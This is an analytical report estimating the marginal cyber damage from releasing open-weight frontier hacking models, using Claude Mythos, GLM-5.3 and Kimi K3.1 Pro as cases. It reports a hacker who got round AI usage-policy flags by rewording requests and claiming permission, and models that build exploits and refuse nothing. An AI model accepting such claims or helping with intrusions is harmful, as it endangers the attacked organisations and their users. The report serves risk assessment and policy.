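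Halstead and Righetti argue that when developers decide which capabilities call for safeguards, they should count misuse costs over only about 6 to 12 months, because after that attackers can switch to an open model that has caught up. They also note that reporting rules often apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Within about a year, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could therefore be matched by one trained with fewer than 10^26. Each dollar also buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computation every year, so the two trends together reduce the cost of matching a model to between a third and a seventeenth of what it was a year earlier.

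Even a short window can include damage that would have happened without the release, and that damage still needs to be subtracted. If attacks are steady and a rival model appears after six months, counting all the damage in a 12-month window would give $12 billion, twice the marginal damage.

### How far open models trail on hacking

Two organisations have measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026).

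| Test | Open model | Matches closed models from | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | November 2025 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, index of cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

AISI's 70 short tasks test separate skills, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does, and only eight require an expert with ten or more years of experience. The simulated attack is the same 32-step intrusion that Mythos Preview completed. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, but nobody defends the network. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates what open models can do.

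AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released in 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed. A later test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), suggests that the gap has stayed about the same since then.

The gap also depends on which ability the analyst cares about. Fasano and colleagues say that GLM-5.3, like Claude Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits on its own. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Nathan Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August, so the gap in exploit building was four or five months. But counting Epoch AI's gap back from August would put GLM-5.3 level only with the closed models of January or February, which were weaker than Mythos Preview.

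Public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The analysis *how far behind are open models* found that the general gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch AI's cyber index, the cyber gap would be about a year, and the marginal damage in the steady example would double.

These gaps are most useful to a frontier developer considering publishing its weights. A company that already makes the best open model should instead estimate when another open model will match its own, which might happen only weeks later.

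### When defenders benefit

Finding a flaw prevents a loss only if attackers would otherwise have used it, somebody writes a fix, and users install the fix in time.

The benefit depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. Defenders find and fix 30, and attackers later find ten. If both find flaws in the same order, defenders will have already fixed all ten. If both find flaws at random, defenders will have fixed about three of the ten, and the attackers may need only one of the other seven. Halstead and Righetti note that automation could increase the overlap, but that different models, instructions and tools could reduce it.

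A fix can even help attackers if it becomes public before users receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet shipped. GLM-5.3 turned them into working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Software makers could close this gap by shipping fixes as soon as they publish them, but many organisations would still take weeks to install the fixes.

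Abandoned software is worse because nobody writes fixes for it, so every flaw the model finds stays useful to attackers for as long as people run the program. Poorly funded organisations have a similar problem even when fixes exist. A small hospital can download a free model, but it still needs staff to test an update and a time when it can switch off its machines.

The estimate should also count only the defensive benefit that releasing the weights adds. Under Anthropic's restricted release, trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, according to Fasano and colleagues. Those discoveries happened without the weights being published, so they don't count towards that benefit. The extra benefit would have gone to defenders outside the programme, including small firms and those outside the United States.

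### How the net effect changes over time

AI speeds up finding flaws, writing exploits and writing fixes much more than installing fixes. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect the danger from worms to come before the benefit of safer new software. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, while Microsoft releases a major one about every three years, so some users would wait much longer than others for safer software. Early attacks might frighten companies into improving their security, as the worms of the early 2000s did.

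Here is an example with invented numbers, using the early surge from before:

| Months after release | Damage added by attackers, per month | Damage prevented by defenders, per month | Net effect, per month | Running total at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $2.0 billion | $0.3 billion | +$1.7 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 4–6 | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | +$0.4 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 7–12 | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | −$0.4 billion | $3.9 billion |

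From the seventh month on, the model prevents more damage each month than it causes. If the last row's rates continued, the running total would not reach zero until month 22. The release would therefore look harmful over 12 months but beneficial over three years.

The estimate changes again if a rival releases a similar model after six months. Without the first release, the year would contain six months with no surge in damage, followed by the first six months of the table, for a total of $6.3 billion. With the release, the total is $3.9 billion. The release appears to save $2.4 billion because it brings forward the benefits as well as the surge.

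That result assumes that defenders would do nothing useful with a six-month delay. If vetted companies had private access to a similar model during those months and fixed enough flaws to halve the attackers' damage, losses without the release would be only $1.8 billion. The release would then cause $2.1 billion in damage. Most respondents to GovAI's survey thought a head start for defenders would reduce the risk, but disagreed about how much.

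### Lambert's case against the alarm

In April 2026, Lambert set out the best-known objections to fears about an open-weight Mythos in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that far fewer people could run the model than could download it. He guessed that it might have eight trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end processors, costing around $10,000 a day. It would also need software tools, and Anthropic's might be much better than anything attackers could build. He thought a release would make the best attackers more powerful but would not suddenly give teenagers a superweapon.

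He also pointed out that people had predicted serious harm from open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both fears had passed. He thought a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models was a good compromise because it left time to study new abilities without ending open models. He accepted that the danger to computer systems was more concrete than the earlier fears and might eventually make some releases hard to justify.

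The cost of computing would stop hobbyists, but probably not established criminals. The $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid would cover 440 days of computing at $10,000 a day. Attackers can also pay a hosting company for the computing they use instead of renting all the hardware themselves.

Running costs are falling too. At advertised prices, a long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far through the attack, so these are not prices for the same ability. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier models within a year. If that holds for hacking, Lambert's cost barrier is temporary.

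Skill is also less of a barrier than it was. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and he left his CV on a server he used for the attacks. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He got around the flags by rewording his requests and saying he had permission.

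This case weakens Lambert's argument about who can use such models, but it also lowers the estimate of how much damage an open release would add. The hacker did not need open weights because he was already getting help from guarded commercial models.

### What else limits criminals

Attackers who can break into more companies still have to make money from them. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a foreign-policy research institute, expects models like Mythos to cause a surge in cybercrime and a temporary shortage of criminal talent. He divides attackers into three groups:

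- Leading states such as Russia and China already have similar abilities and succeed so often that the model mainly lowers their costs.
- Advanced criminal gangs are also capable enough already, but could attack more targets for the same money.
- Less well-funded states and criminals would gain the most.

Lewis's view implies that an analyst should assign most of the uplift to the last group. The experts in GovAI's survey were more worried about leading states, at least for worms. The two views are compatible if states could already launch a worm, since the model would then add little to a risk that was high without it.

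Criminals may also have no reason to change methods. Sanabria (2026) reports in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that by September he had seen no increase in attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker. He suspects that attackers still earn enough from flaws that are several years old. But he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it becomes able to run a whole attack, because they want easy money.

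Slow adoption by criminals lowers the total damage but can raise the share that is marginal. Suppose damage climbs steadily from zero to $1 billion a month over the year, for a total of $6 billion. If a rival's model would have started the same climb six months later, damage that year without the release would have been $1.5 billion. The marginal damage is therefore $4.5 billion, or 75% of the total, compared with 50% if each model caused damage at a constant rate. The share would be lower if criminals spent the six months practising on weaker models and then adopted the rival's model faster.

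### Was an open-weight Mythos "fine"?

In autumn 2026 Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of change. He expected a leak to look "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

Then a run of critical flaws in widely used software and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance led some people to speak of a "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. He also stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. An attacker with the Firefox exploit, for example, still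 has to get people to visit a particular website.

Neither the quiet month nor the bad one is strong evidence. VulnCheck puts the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use at 80 days, so a month was too short to show much. The October disclosures were mostly flaws that people found and began to fix. Lambert also notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

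Lambert's distinction between an acceleration and a step change is useful, but an acceleration still causes damage. If attackers with the model cause an extra $1 billion of damage a month, getting it five months early adds $5 billion. At $20 billion a month, it adds $100 billion. His argument holds only if the monthly rate is low and the gap is short, and he doesn't estimate the rate.

### When every release looks inevitable

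Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Lambert similarly argues that if American companies stop building the best open models, another country will build them. A developer that accepts these arguments can conclude that its own release does almost no harm.

Subtracting the damage that other developers would cause anyway understates the total when several developers do it at once. Suppose three developers have equivalent models ready, and the first release will lead to $1 billion of damage a month for a year. Each assumes that the other two will publish within a month whatever it does, so it estimates its own marginal damage at $1 billion. All three publish, and the damage is $12 billion. Their estimates add up to only $3 billion because each subtracted the same $11 billion.

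Comparing each release with a world where nobody publishes is the opposite mistake, because it counts the same damage more than once. Each of the three developers would report $12 billion, for a total of $36 billion. An analyst can avoid this by using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each developer's contribution over every order in which the three might publish. If the releases come close together, the first adds $12 billion and the others add nothing. Each developer goes first in a third of the orders, so each one's share is $4 billion.

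A single developer deciding whether to publish still needs the ordinary marginal damage, but it should account for the probability that rivals publish. Suppose each of the two rivals has an independent 50% chance of publishing within a month, and otherwise won't publish that year. The marginal damage is $12 billion if neither publishes, which has a 25% chance, and $1 billion if at least one does. The expected marginal damage is therefore 25% of $12 billion plus 75% of $1 billion, or $3.75 billion. Treating the rivals' releases as certain would give $1 billion. The probabilities may also depend on the developer's decision, since a rival might wait if the developer waits, or hurry if the developer publishes.

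A government considering a rule for all three developers should start from the full $12 billion, because the rule would change all three decisions. If a fourth developer outside the government's control would publish an equivalent model after six months, the rule would prevent $6 billion in damage.

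## One release estimated by several methods: an open-weight Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general use. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that publishing the weights instead would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. He did not say he used any of the methods described so far, so each can serve as a check on his figure.

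### What the model could do

*Claude Mythos #2*, by the blogger thezvi, collects Anthropic's test results and the arguments about them. The biggest change was in writing exploits. In one test, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 72.4% of attempts, compared with fewer than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. In another, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash they caused on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. That suggests a release could turn people without security training into capable attackers, as well as speed up existing attackers.

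The ability to find flaws improved less. By February, Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Halstead and Righetti. The security company Aisle gave eight small, cheap models the code containing one of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had found, and all eight detected it. But Aisle had told them where to look, and most of the open models raised too many false alarms to be useful for searching a whole program.

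Mythos Preview at first failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version completed AISI's 32-step intrusion in six of ten attempts, up from three, and in three of ten attempts finished a second simulation that no model had finished before. By then Anthropic had a close rival in OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step intrusion in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

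When Anthropic announced the restricted release, developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic planned to publish the details of each flaw 135 days after reporting it privately. An open-weight release in April would therefore have let attackers search for nearly all of these flaws while they were still unpatched.

The restricted release also affected the baseline. JD Work, whom thezvi cites, expected attackers who had been saving secret exploits to use them before defenders patched the flaws. Any damage from that rush belongs in the baseline, because the announcement alone was enough to cause it.

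### What Greenblatt estimated

Greenblatt was correcting an earlier statement of his own. He called his new views "low confidence, non-expert" and gave two estimates:

- If Anthropic had published the weights in February, or did so the next day, the damage would be hundreds of billions of dollars, possibly $1 trillion.
- If it had offered Mythos as a public service in early March, with whatever safeguards it could build in a few weeks, the damage would be tens of billions. The typical American would not have noticed much chaos.

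He did not expect even the open-weight release to cause huge damage within days. He thought skilled attackers would get around hurried safeguards. He expected most of them not to do great financial damage, but thought they might seriously harm American national security.

The two estimates imply that open weights are roughly ten times as damaging as a guarded service. Anterola and colleagues assumed multipliers that imply smaller ratios, 3.3 for low-skilled attackers and 4.4 for states, but none of the three ratios comes from data.

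Boaz Barak of OpenAI opposed the restriction and urged Anthropic to release Mythos with safeguards that refused too much at first. His reason was that developers learn more about a model when the public uses it. He also considered it risky to keep models for internal use. His proposal resembles Greenblatt's second case, so he could accept an estimate of tens of billions and still think the release worthwhile.

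Greenblatt gave no time period and no list of losses, and said the total depends on "how you do the accounting". Testing his claim requires filling these gaps. Suppose all the damage happens in the first year, "hundreds of billions" means a median of $300 billion, and a "substantial chance" of $1 trillion means 15%. A lognormal distribution fitted to those figures has a mean of about $590 billion and a 5% chance of less than $44 billion. The checks below use the $300 billion median rather than the higher mean, which makes the claim easier to support. These assumptions and all the calculations that follow are original to this report.

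### What $300 billion would take

An extra $300 billion would be a 60% rise on the $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for a year of cybercrime, or 30% to 300% using the ends of their interval. But a model that is good at hacking would have little effect on much of the fraud in that baseline. Losses that begin with an exploited software flaw are roughly $62 billion a year, and they would have to grow to nearly six times that to add $300 billion.

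A sixfold increase in losses is more plausible than it sounds because the factors multiply. In the earlier example, losses rose by 61% when exploits arrived three days after disclosure instead of three weeks. If attackers also used 1.9 times as many flaws and broke into unpatched systems at 1.9 times the daily rate, losses would be 5.8 times as high (1.61 × 1.9 × 1.9). The main uncertainty is whether criminals could make money from so many break-ins.

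The choice of which costs to count could change the result just as much. The $500 billion baseline leaves out interrupted business, and after NotPetya about four-fifths of the measured loss fell on the victims' customers. If that happened again, at most $59 billion of the $300 billion would be the kind of loss the baseline counts, a rise of at most 12% over the baseline. Counting defence spending would raise the estimate, because a 50% emergency increase in the world's security budgets would cost $100 billion even if every attack failed.

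Estimates from models of particular attacks depend heavily on the baseline losses assumed. Murray and colleagues studied nine attack types, but their results can't be used directly for Mythos because they reflect the uplift from 2025 AI systems. Their formula can still show what would have to change for ransomware to cause an extra $300 billion in damage. Anterola and colleagues assumed 50,000 ransomware attempts on large companies a year, at a cost of $100 billion. Adding $300 billion to that would take twice as many attempts, a success rate of 70% instead of 50%, and an average loss of $5.7 million instead of $4 million. FBI complaints imply a much lower baseline of $1.2 billion for ransomware worldwide, from which adding $300 billion would be a 250-fold increase.

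Worms could cause $300 billion in damage with far fewer attacks. It would take three worst-case worms at $100 billion each, or 30 attacks the size of NotPetya, one every 12 days for a year. But the first worst-case worm would frighten companies into patching and disconnecting their systems, so the second and third would probably cost less. The highest answers in the survey by Halstead and Righetti imply $52 billion a year in added damage, about a sixth of $300 billion, and that figure applies only if Mythos would meet the survey's condition on elite exploits. With an even chance of that, the expected addition would be $26 billion a year.

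In insurers' models, losses on this scale are possible but very rare. If insurance covers 10–20% of losses, the three established models' one-in-200-year results correspond to total losses of $100–460 billion. So if all of Greenblatt's damage came from catastrophes, the release would have created an even chance, within a year, of a loss that insurers expect about once in 200 years.

Of the extreme cyber scenarios, only a payments failure is costly enough to account for much of the total. Lloyd's puts its average cost at $3.5 trillion over five years, so each percentage point that a release adds to the probability of such a failure adds $35 billion to the expected loss. For the mildest American blackout, each point adds only $2.4 billion.

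### Adding up the parts

The table below combines the parts that have a usable dollar estimate. The percentages for security spending and the payments failure are guesses.

| Source of damage | Assumption | First-year damage |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attacks through published flaws | 24–61% more than $62 billion | $15–38 billion |
| Worms | Lowest model result to highest survey result | $1–52 billion |
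| Emergency security spending | 10–50% more than $200 billion | $20–100 billion |
| Payments failure | 0.1–1 percentage point more likely | $3.5–35 billion |
| Total | | About $40–225 billion |

The top of this range reaches Greenblatt's "hundreds of billions", but only if every part of the estimate is near its maximum. To reach $300 billion, the chance of a payments failure would have to be another two percentage points higher at the top of the range, or more than seven points higher at the bottom.

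The total leaves out some harms, such as espionage and attacks that use unpublished flaws. It also leaves out everything defenders would gain from the model. Some worms would use published flaws too, so the first two rows may overlap.

The total is gross harm, so it includes damage that rival open models could have caused anyway. Those models followed Mythos Preview within months, with GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. If damage came at a steady rate, a lead of four to seven months would make the marginal damage for the year about $13 billion to $131 billion. Greenblatt did not say whether he had subtracted the damage other models would do.

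### How the methods compare

| Method | What it covers | Main input | Source and rough width of uncertainty | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up cybercrime | Fraud, hacking and security spending | The percentage increase | Judgement about the baseline: factor of 10. Uplift unmeasured | Too low for disruption, too high if fraud barely changes |
| Incident records | Known past losses, mostly American | The shape of the tail | Choice of curve: factor of 11 for the one-in-200-year loss | Too low, because past attackers lacked the model |
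| Exploitation rates | Attacks through published flaws | Share of flaws attacked, speed of patching | Different definitions of exploitation: factor of 4 for the share alone | Too low for secret flaws, too high if criminals cannot profit from more break-ins |
| Attack models | Chosen types of attack | Attempts, success rate, loss | Assumed inputs: factor of about 80 for ransomware | Too low for attacks left out, otherwise unclear |
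| Expert survey | Worms that destroy or encrypt data | Opinions of 17–21 people per round | Disagreement and doubt: factor of 10 to 100 within each group | Direct dollar answers probably too high |
| Insurers' models | Insured losses from widespread events | Event rates, mostly from judgement | Differences between vendors: factor of 2.3, more after scaling to total losses | Too low for state attacks and uninsured victims |
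| Scenario costing | One imagined disaster | Its probability | Severity: factor of 7 for a payments failure. Probability nearly unlimited | Cost too high if people adapt, probability unclear |
| Greenblatt's guess | Unspecified | Personal judgement | His own range: more than a factor of 10 | Too high as marginal damage if it ignores rival models |

A narrow range in the fourth column does not mean a method is more accurate. Insurers' models differ by only a factor of 2.3 partly because they all leave out the same kinds of loss.

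Much of the gap between the estimates comes from what each one covers. Halstead and Righetti's model gives $1–10 billion a year for the first major worm, and Greenblatt gives hundreds of billions for everything people might do with Mythos. Both could be right if most of the damage came from ransomware, theft and emergency repairs. The insurers' figures count what insurers pay, while the cybercrime baseline includes spending on prevention.

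Greenblatt and Lambert, by contrast, disagree about the same event, largely over how many people would use the model for crime and how much damage each could do. Lambert thought the world would have been more or less fine if the weights had leaked in April. He objected in Interconnects that the alarm over Mythos "conflates too many general unknowns" into one policy recommendation.

If each attacker who used the model caused an extra $10 million of damage a year, reaching Greenblatt's figure of $300 billion would take 30,000 attackers. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the world has 10,000 to 100,000 lone professionals with moderate hacking skills, so this would take at least 30% of them, or a large number of amateurs whom the model had made equally effective. At $100 million each, 3,000 attackers would be enough, and established gangs might be able to supply that many. Nobody has good data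 on how many attackers there would be or how much damage each would add.

The other disagreement is about defenders. Greenblatt thought they could patch much faster in an emergency, but that many systems would still stay unpatched. thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin, who expected models like Mythos to eventually help well-funded defenders, but feared for hospitals and local governments that don't regularly install even ordinary updates. If most losses fell on such organisations, a fast response by Microsoft or Google would reduce the total by less than one would expect from the number of patches.

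### What Kimi K3.1 Pro can test

Experts disagreed about how soon an open model would catch up. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that defenders had about six months. Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi, expected models with Mythos's hacking skills to be generally available in one to two years. In July, AISI warned that its measurements of how far open models lag did not predict whether they would repeat the latest jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

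At least one did, on simulated attacks. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). On 8 December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

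| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the tests but did not need to for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused nothing. A successful Kimi run cost about $42.

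Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equally good. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 61%. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model.

Several differences make the release a poor test of Greenblatt's damage estimate, even though a model with comparable attack skills is now open to anyone.

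First, very little time has passed. If $300 billion of damage were spread evenly over a year, about $29 billion would occur in five weeks, compared with $48 billion from ordinary cybercrime. But if damage rose steadily from zero as criminals learned to use the model, less than 1% of the year's total, or about $3 billion, would occur in the first five weeks. Even $29 billion would take time to show up in the records, because many victims discover a breach late or never report it.

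Insurance prices respond slowly too. Cyber policies usually last a year, so most of those in force in early December began before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If premiums rise at the next renewals, the rise could reflect insurers' fears as much as their claims, and competition between insurers could hide an increase in losses. Official warnings are also a poor measure of damage. In April, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street executives to an urgent meeting about cyber risk, but this shows only that they thought the danger was serious.

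Defenders also had about seven months to prepare. Greenblatt's estimate concerned a release in February or April, when almost none of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were patched. By November, the 135-day period had ended for anything Anthropic reported before mid-June. If attackers with Kimi K3.1 Pro do little damage, that may be because the restricted release worked, so it would not show that an open-weight release in April would have been safe.

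Moonshot also reduced its model's hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. The AISI results show that the model was still considerably skilled at attacking networks. That is not surprising, because Mythos itself got its hacking skills mostly from general training in programming, according to thezvi.

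The reduction may have had more effect on exploit writing, which AISI did not test. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency, found that K3 never produced an exploit of the most serious kind in 41 attempts, while the leading models averaged 20 successes. If K3.1 Pro has the same weakness, attackers could use it to break into badly protected companies without making Halstead and Righetti's worms any more likely. But other developers could train the missing skills back into the published weights.

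Even a perfect measurement of the damage from Kimi K3.1 Pro would not isolate the effect of open release, because GLM-5.3 had been available since August. Attackers who already had GLM-5.3 would gain less from Kimi than they would have from Mythos in April.

GPT-5.5 is a weak test of Greenblatt's smaller estimate, that a guarded public service would cause tens of billions of dollars in damage. As Epoch AI notes, sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. That is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but Greenblatt had not predicted a catastrophe from a guarded service. An extra $30 billion would be 6% of a year's cybercrime damage, which would be hard to detect because the total already grows by more than that.

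The next open models may provide a harder test. AISI expects that during 2027, open-weight models will match the abilities of today's best closed models. Those closed models include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the well-secured network in every run it completed.

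## Using damage estimates in release decisions

The estimated marginal damage from an open-weight Mythos ranges from $13 billion to $131 billion. A range this wide can still guide a decision if the best option is the same throughout it. If publishing the weights brought $5 billion in benefits, including gains to defenders, the release would do more harm than good even at the low end, and a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If the benefits were $50 billion, the release would be worthwhile at the low end of the damage range but not at the high end, so the developer would need better evidence or an option with tolerable results at both ends.

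### How much harm counts as severe

Lawmakers and developers have put dollar amounts on severe harm, but not probabilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk" (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The final text of New York's RAISE Act defines the term the same way (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

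OpenAI gives one definition in its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own safety policy, and another in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before putting a model on the market, and may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*.

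| Rule | Amount of harm | Single event or total? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Over $1 billion in property damage or loss, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Single incident | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Not specified | No figure |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | $1 billion in property damage or loss, or over 50 deaths | Single incident | No figure |
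| EU code of practice | No dollar amount | Not specified | "Acceptable" |

A release would probably do most of its damage through many smaller crimes, which the single-incident test leaves out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an early draft of SB 53 covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording might have included one gang's campaign of such crimes.

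The state laws are narrow in other ways too. They count a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal runs personally, using an exploit from the model, seems to fall outside the definition. Lost profits at a victim's customers made up about four-fifths of the measured loss from NotPetya, but they might not count as property loss. Nobody has said how likely a "material" risk has to be, so developers could disagree about whether a 1% chance of a $5 billion incident, an expected loss of $50 million, is material.

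SB 53 doesn't prohibit developers from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and its maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion.

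Most companies define their cyber thresholds by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum listed six members' thresholds as of January 2026, and none included a dollar amount. Google DeepMind's came closest to describing marginal damage, referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Only Meta listed widespread losses from fraud and scams, which build up over many small crimes.

### Three decision rules

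A developer can act when a capability appears, when expected marginal damage exceeds the benefit of releasing, or when the chance of a very large loss passes a limit.

The capability rule is the easiest to apply because the developer can run the tests before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI then found that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for writing exploits, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent browser flaws. Astra also did well on that test and used two previously unknown flaws.

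A rule that bases the response only on test results requires the same response whether rivals are a year behind or published an equivalent model last week. It also doesn't specify how much to spend on precautions.

Comparing expected damage with benefits answers both questions, but it requires dollar figures for both damage and benefits. It also treats a steady loss like Model A's in the first section the same as a rare disaster like Model B's if their average damage is equal.

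A rule that no release may create more than a 0.5% yearly chance of losses above $50 billion would allow Model A but not Model B, which creates a 1% chance. But this probability is the number analysts know least about. The rule applies to each release separately, so it would allow ten releases that each create an independent 0.5% chance and together create a chance of almost 5%. It would also allow a model that reliably added $40 billion a year in fraud, because that loss is below the threshold.

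### A decision with three options

This example covers a single year. The damage estimates for open weights are $13 billion, $40 billion and $130 billion, roughly the bottom, middle and top of the range for Mythos. The benefits and the shares of damage are invented.

- **Open weights now** brings $30 billion in benefits and all of the damage.
- **Restricted release** lets only vetted users have the model all year. It brings $14 billion in benefits and 5% of the damage.
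- **Delay with defender access** gives the model to vetted defenders for six months, after which the developer publishes the weights. Half a year of open access is worth $15 billion and the defenders' head start another $7 billion, for a total of $22 billion. Half a year of attacks would do 50% of the damage, but the flaws that defenders have fixed reduce this to 30%.

The table shows benefits minus damage. Withholding the model completely would score zero.

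| Option | Low damage | Middle damage | High damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights now | +$17.0 billion | −$10.0 billion | −$100.0 billion |
| Restricted release | +$13.4 billion | **+$12.0 billion** | **+$7.5 billion** |
| Delay with defender access | **+$18.1 billion** | +$10.0 billion | −$17.0 billion |

Restricted release is the best option for any damage estimate between $32 billion and $280 billion. Two analysts who estimated the damage at $50 billion and $250 billion would therefore recommend the same thing. Above $280 billion, even restricted release would do more harm than good, so the developer should withhold the model.

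The result in the low column is less secure because delay beats immediate publication by only $1.1 billion, and slightly higher benefits from open weights would reverse the order. The result in the middle column depends on how well the restrictions work. If restricted release allowed more than 10% of the damage instead of 5%, delay would be the better option. GovAI's survey respondents disagreed widely about how much safeguards and a head start would help, so the assumed shares of damage deserve as much scrutiny as the damage estimate.

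The other two rules can give different answers. Suppose publishing the weights immediately would raise the chance of a $100 billion loss by 3 percentage points. If the other options raised it in proportion to their shares of the damage, delay would add 0.9 points and restricted release 0.15. A limit of 0.5 points would then allow only restricted release, even if the low damage estimate were correct. A capability rule might exclude immediate publication in every column, but it would not determine which of the other two options to choose.

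### Who gets the benefits

Benefits should be measured against the same baseline as damage, so if a rival will publish an equivalent model in six months, only the first six months of benefits count. Defenders' gains should be counted once, either as a benefit or as a reduction in damage.

Restrictions can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. It warned other users that its safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. If that is right, small organisations are waiting for access during the months when it would help them most.

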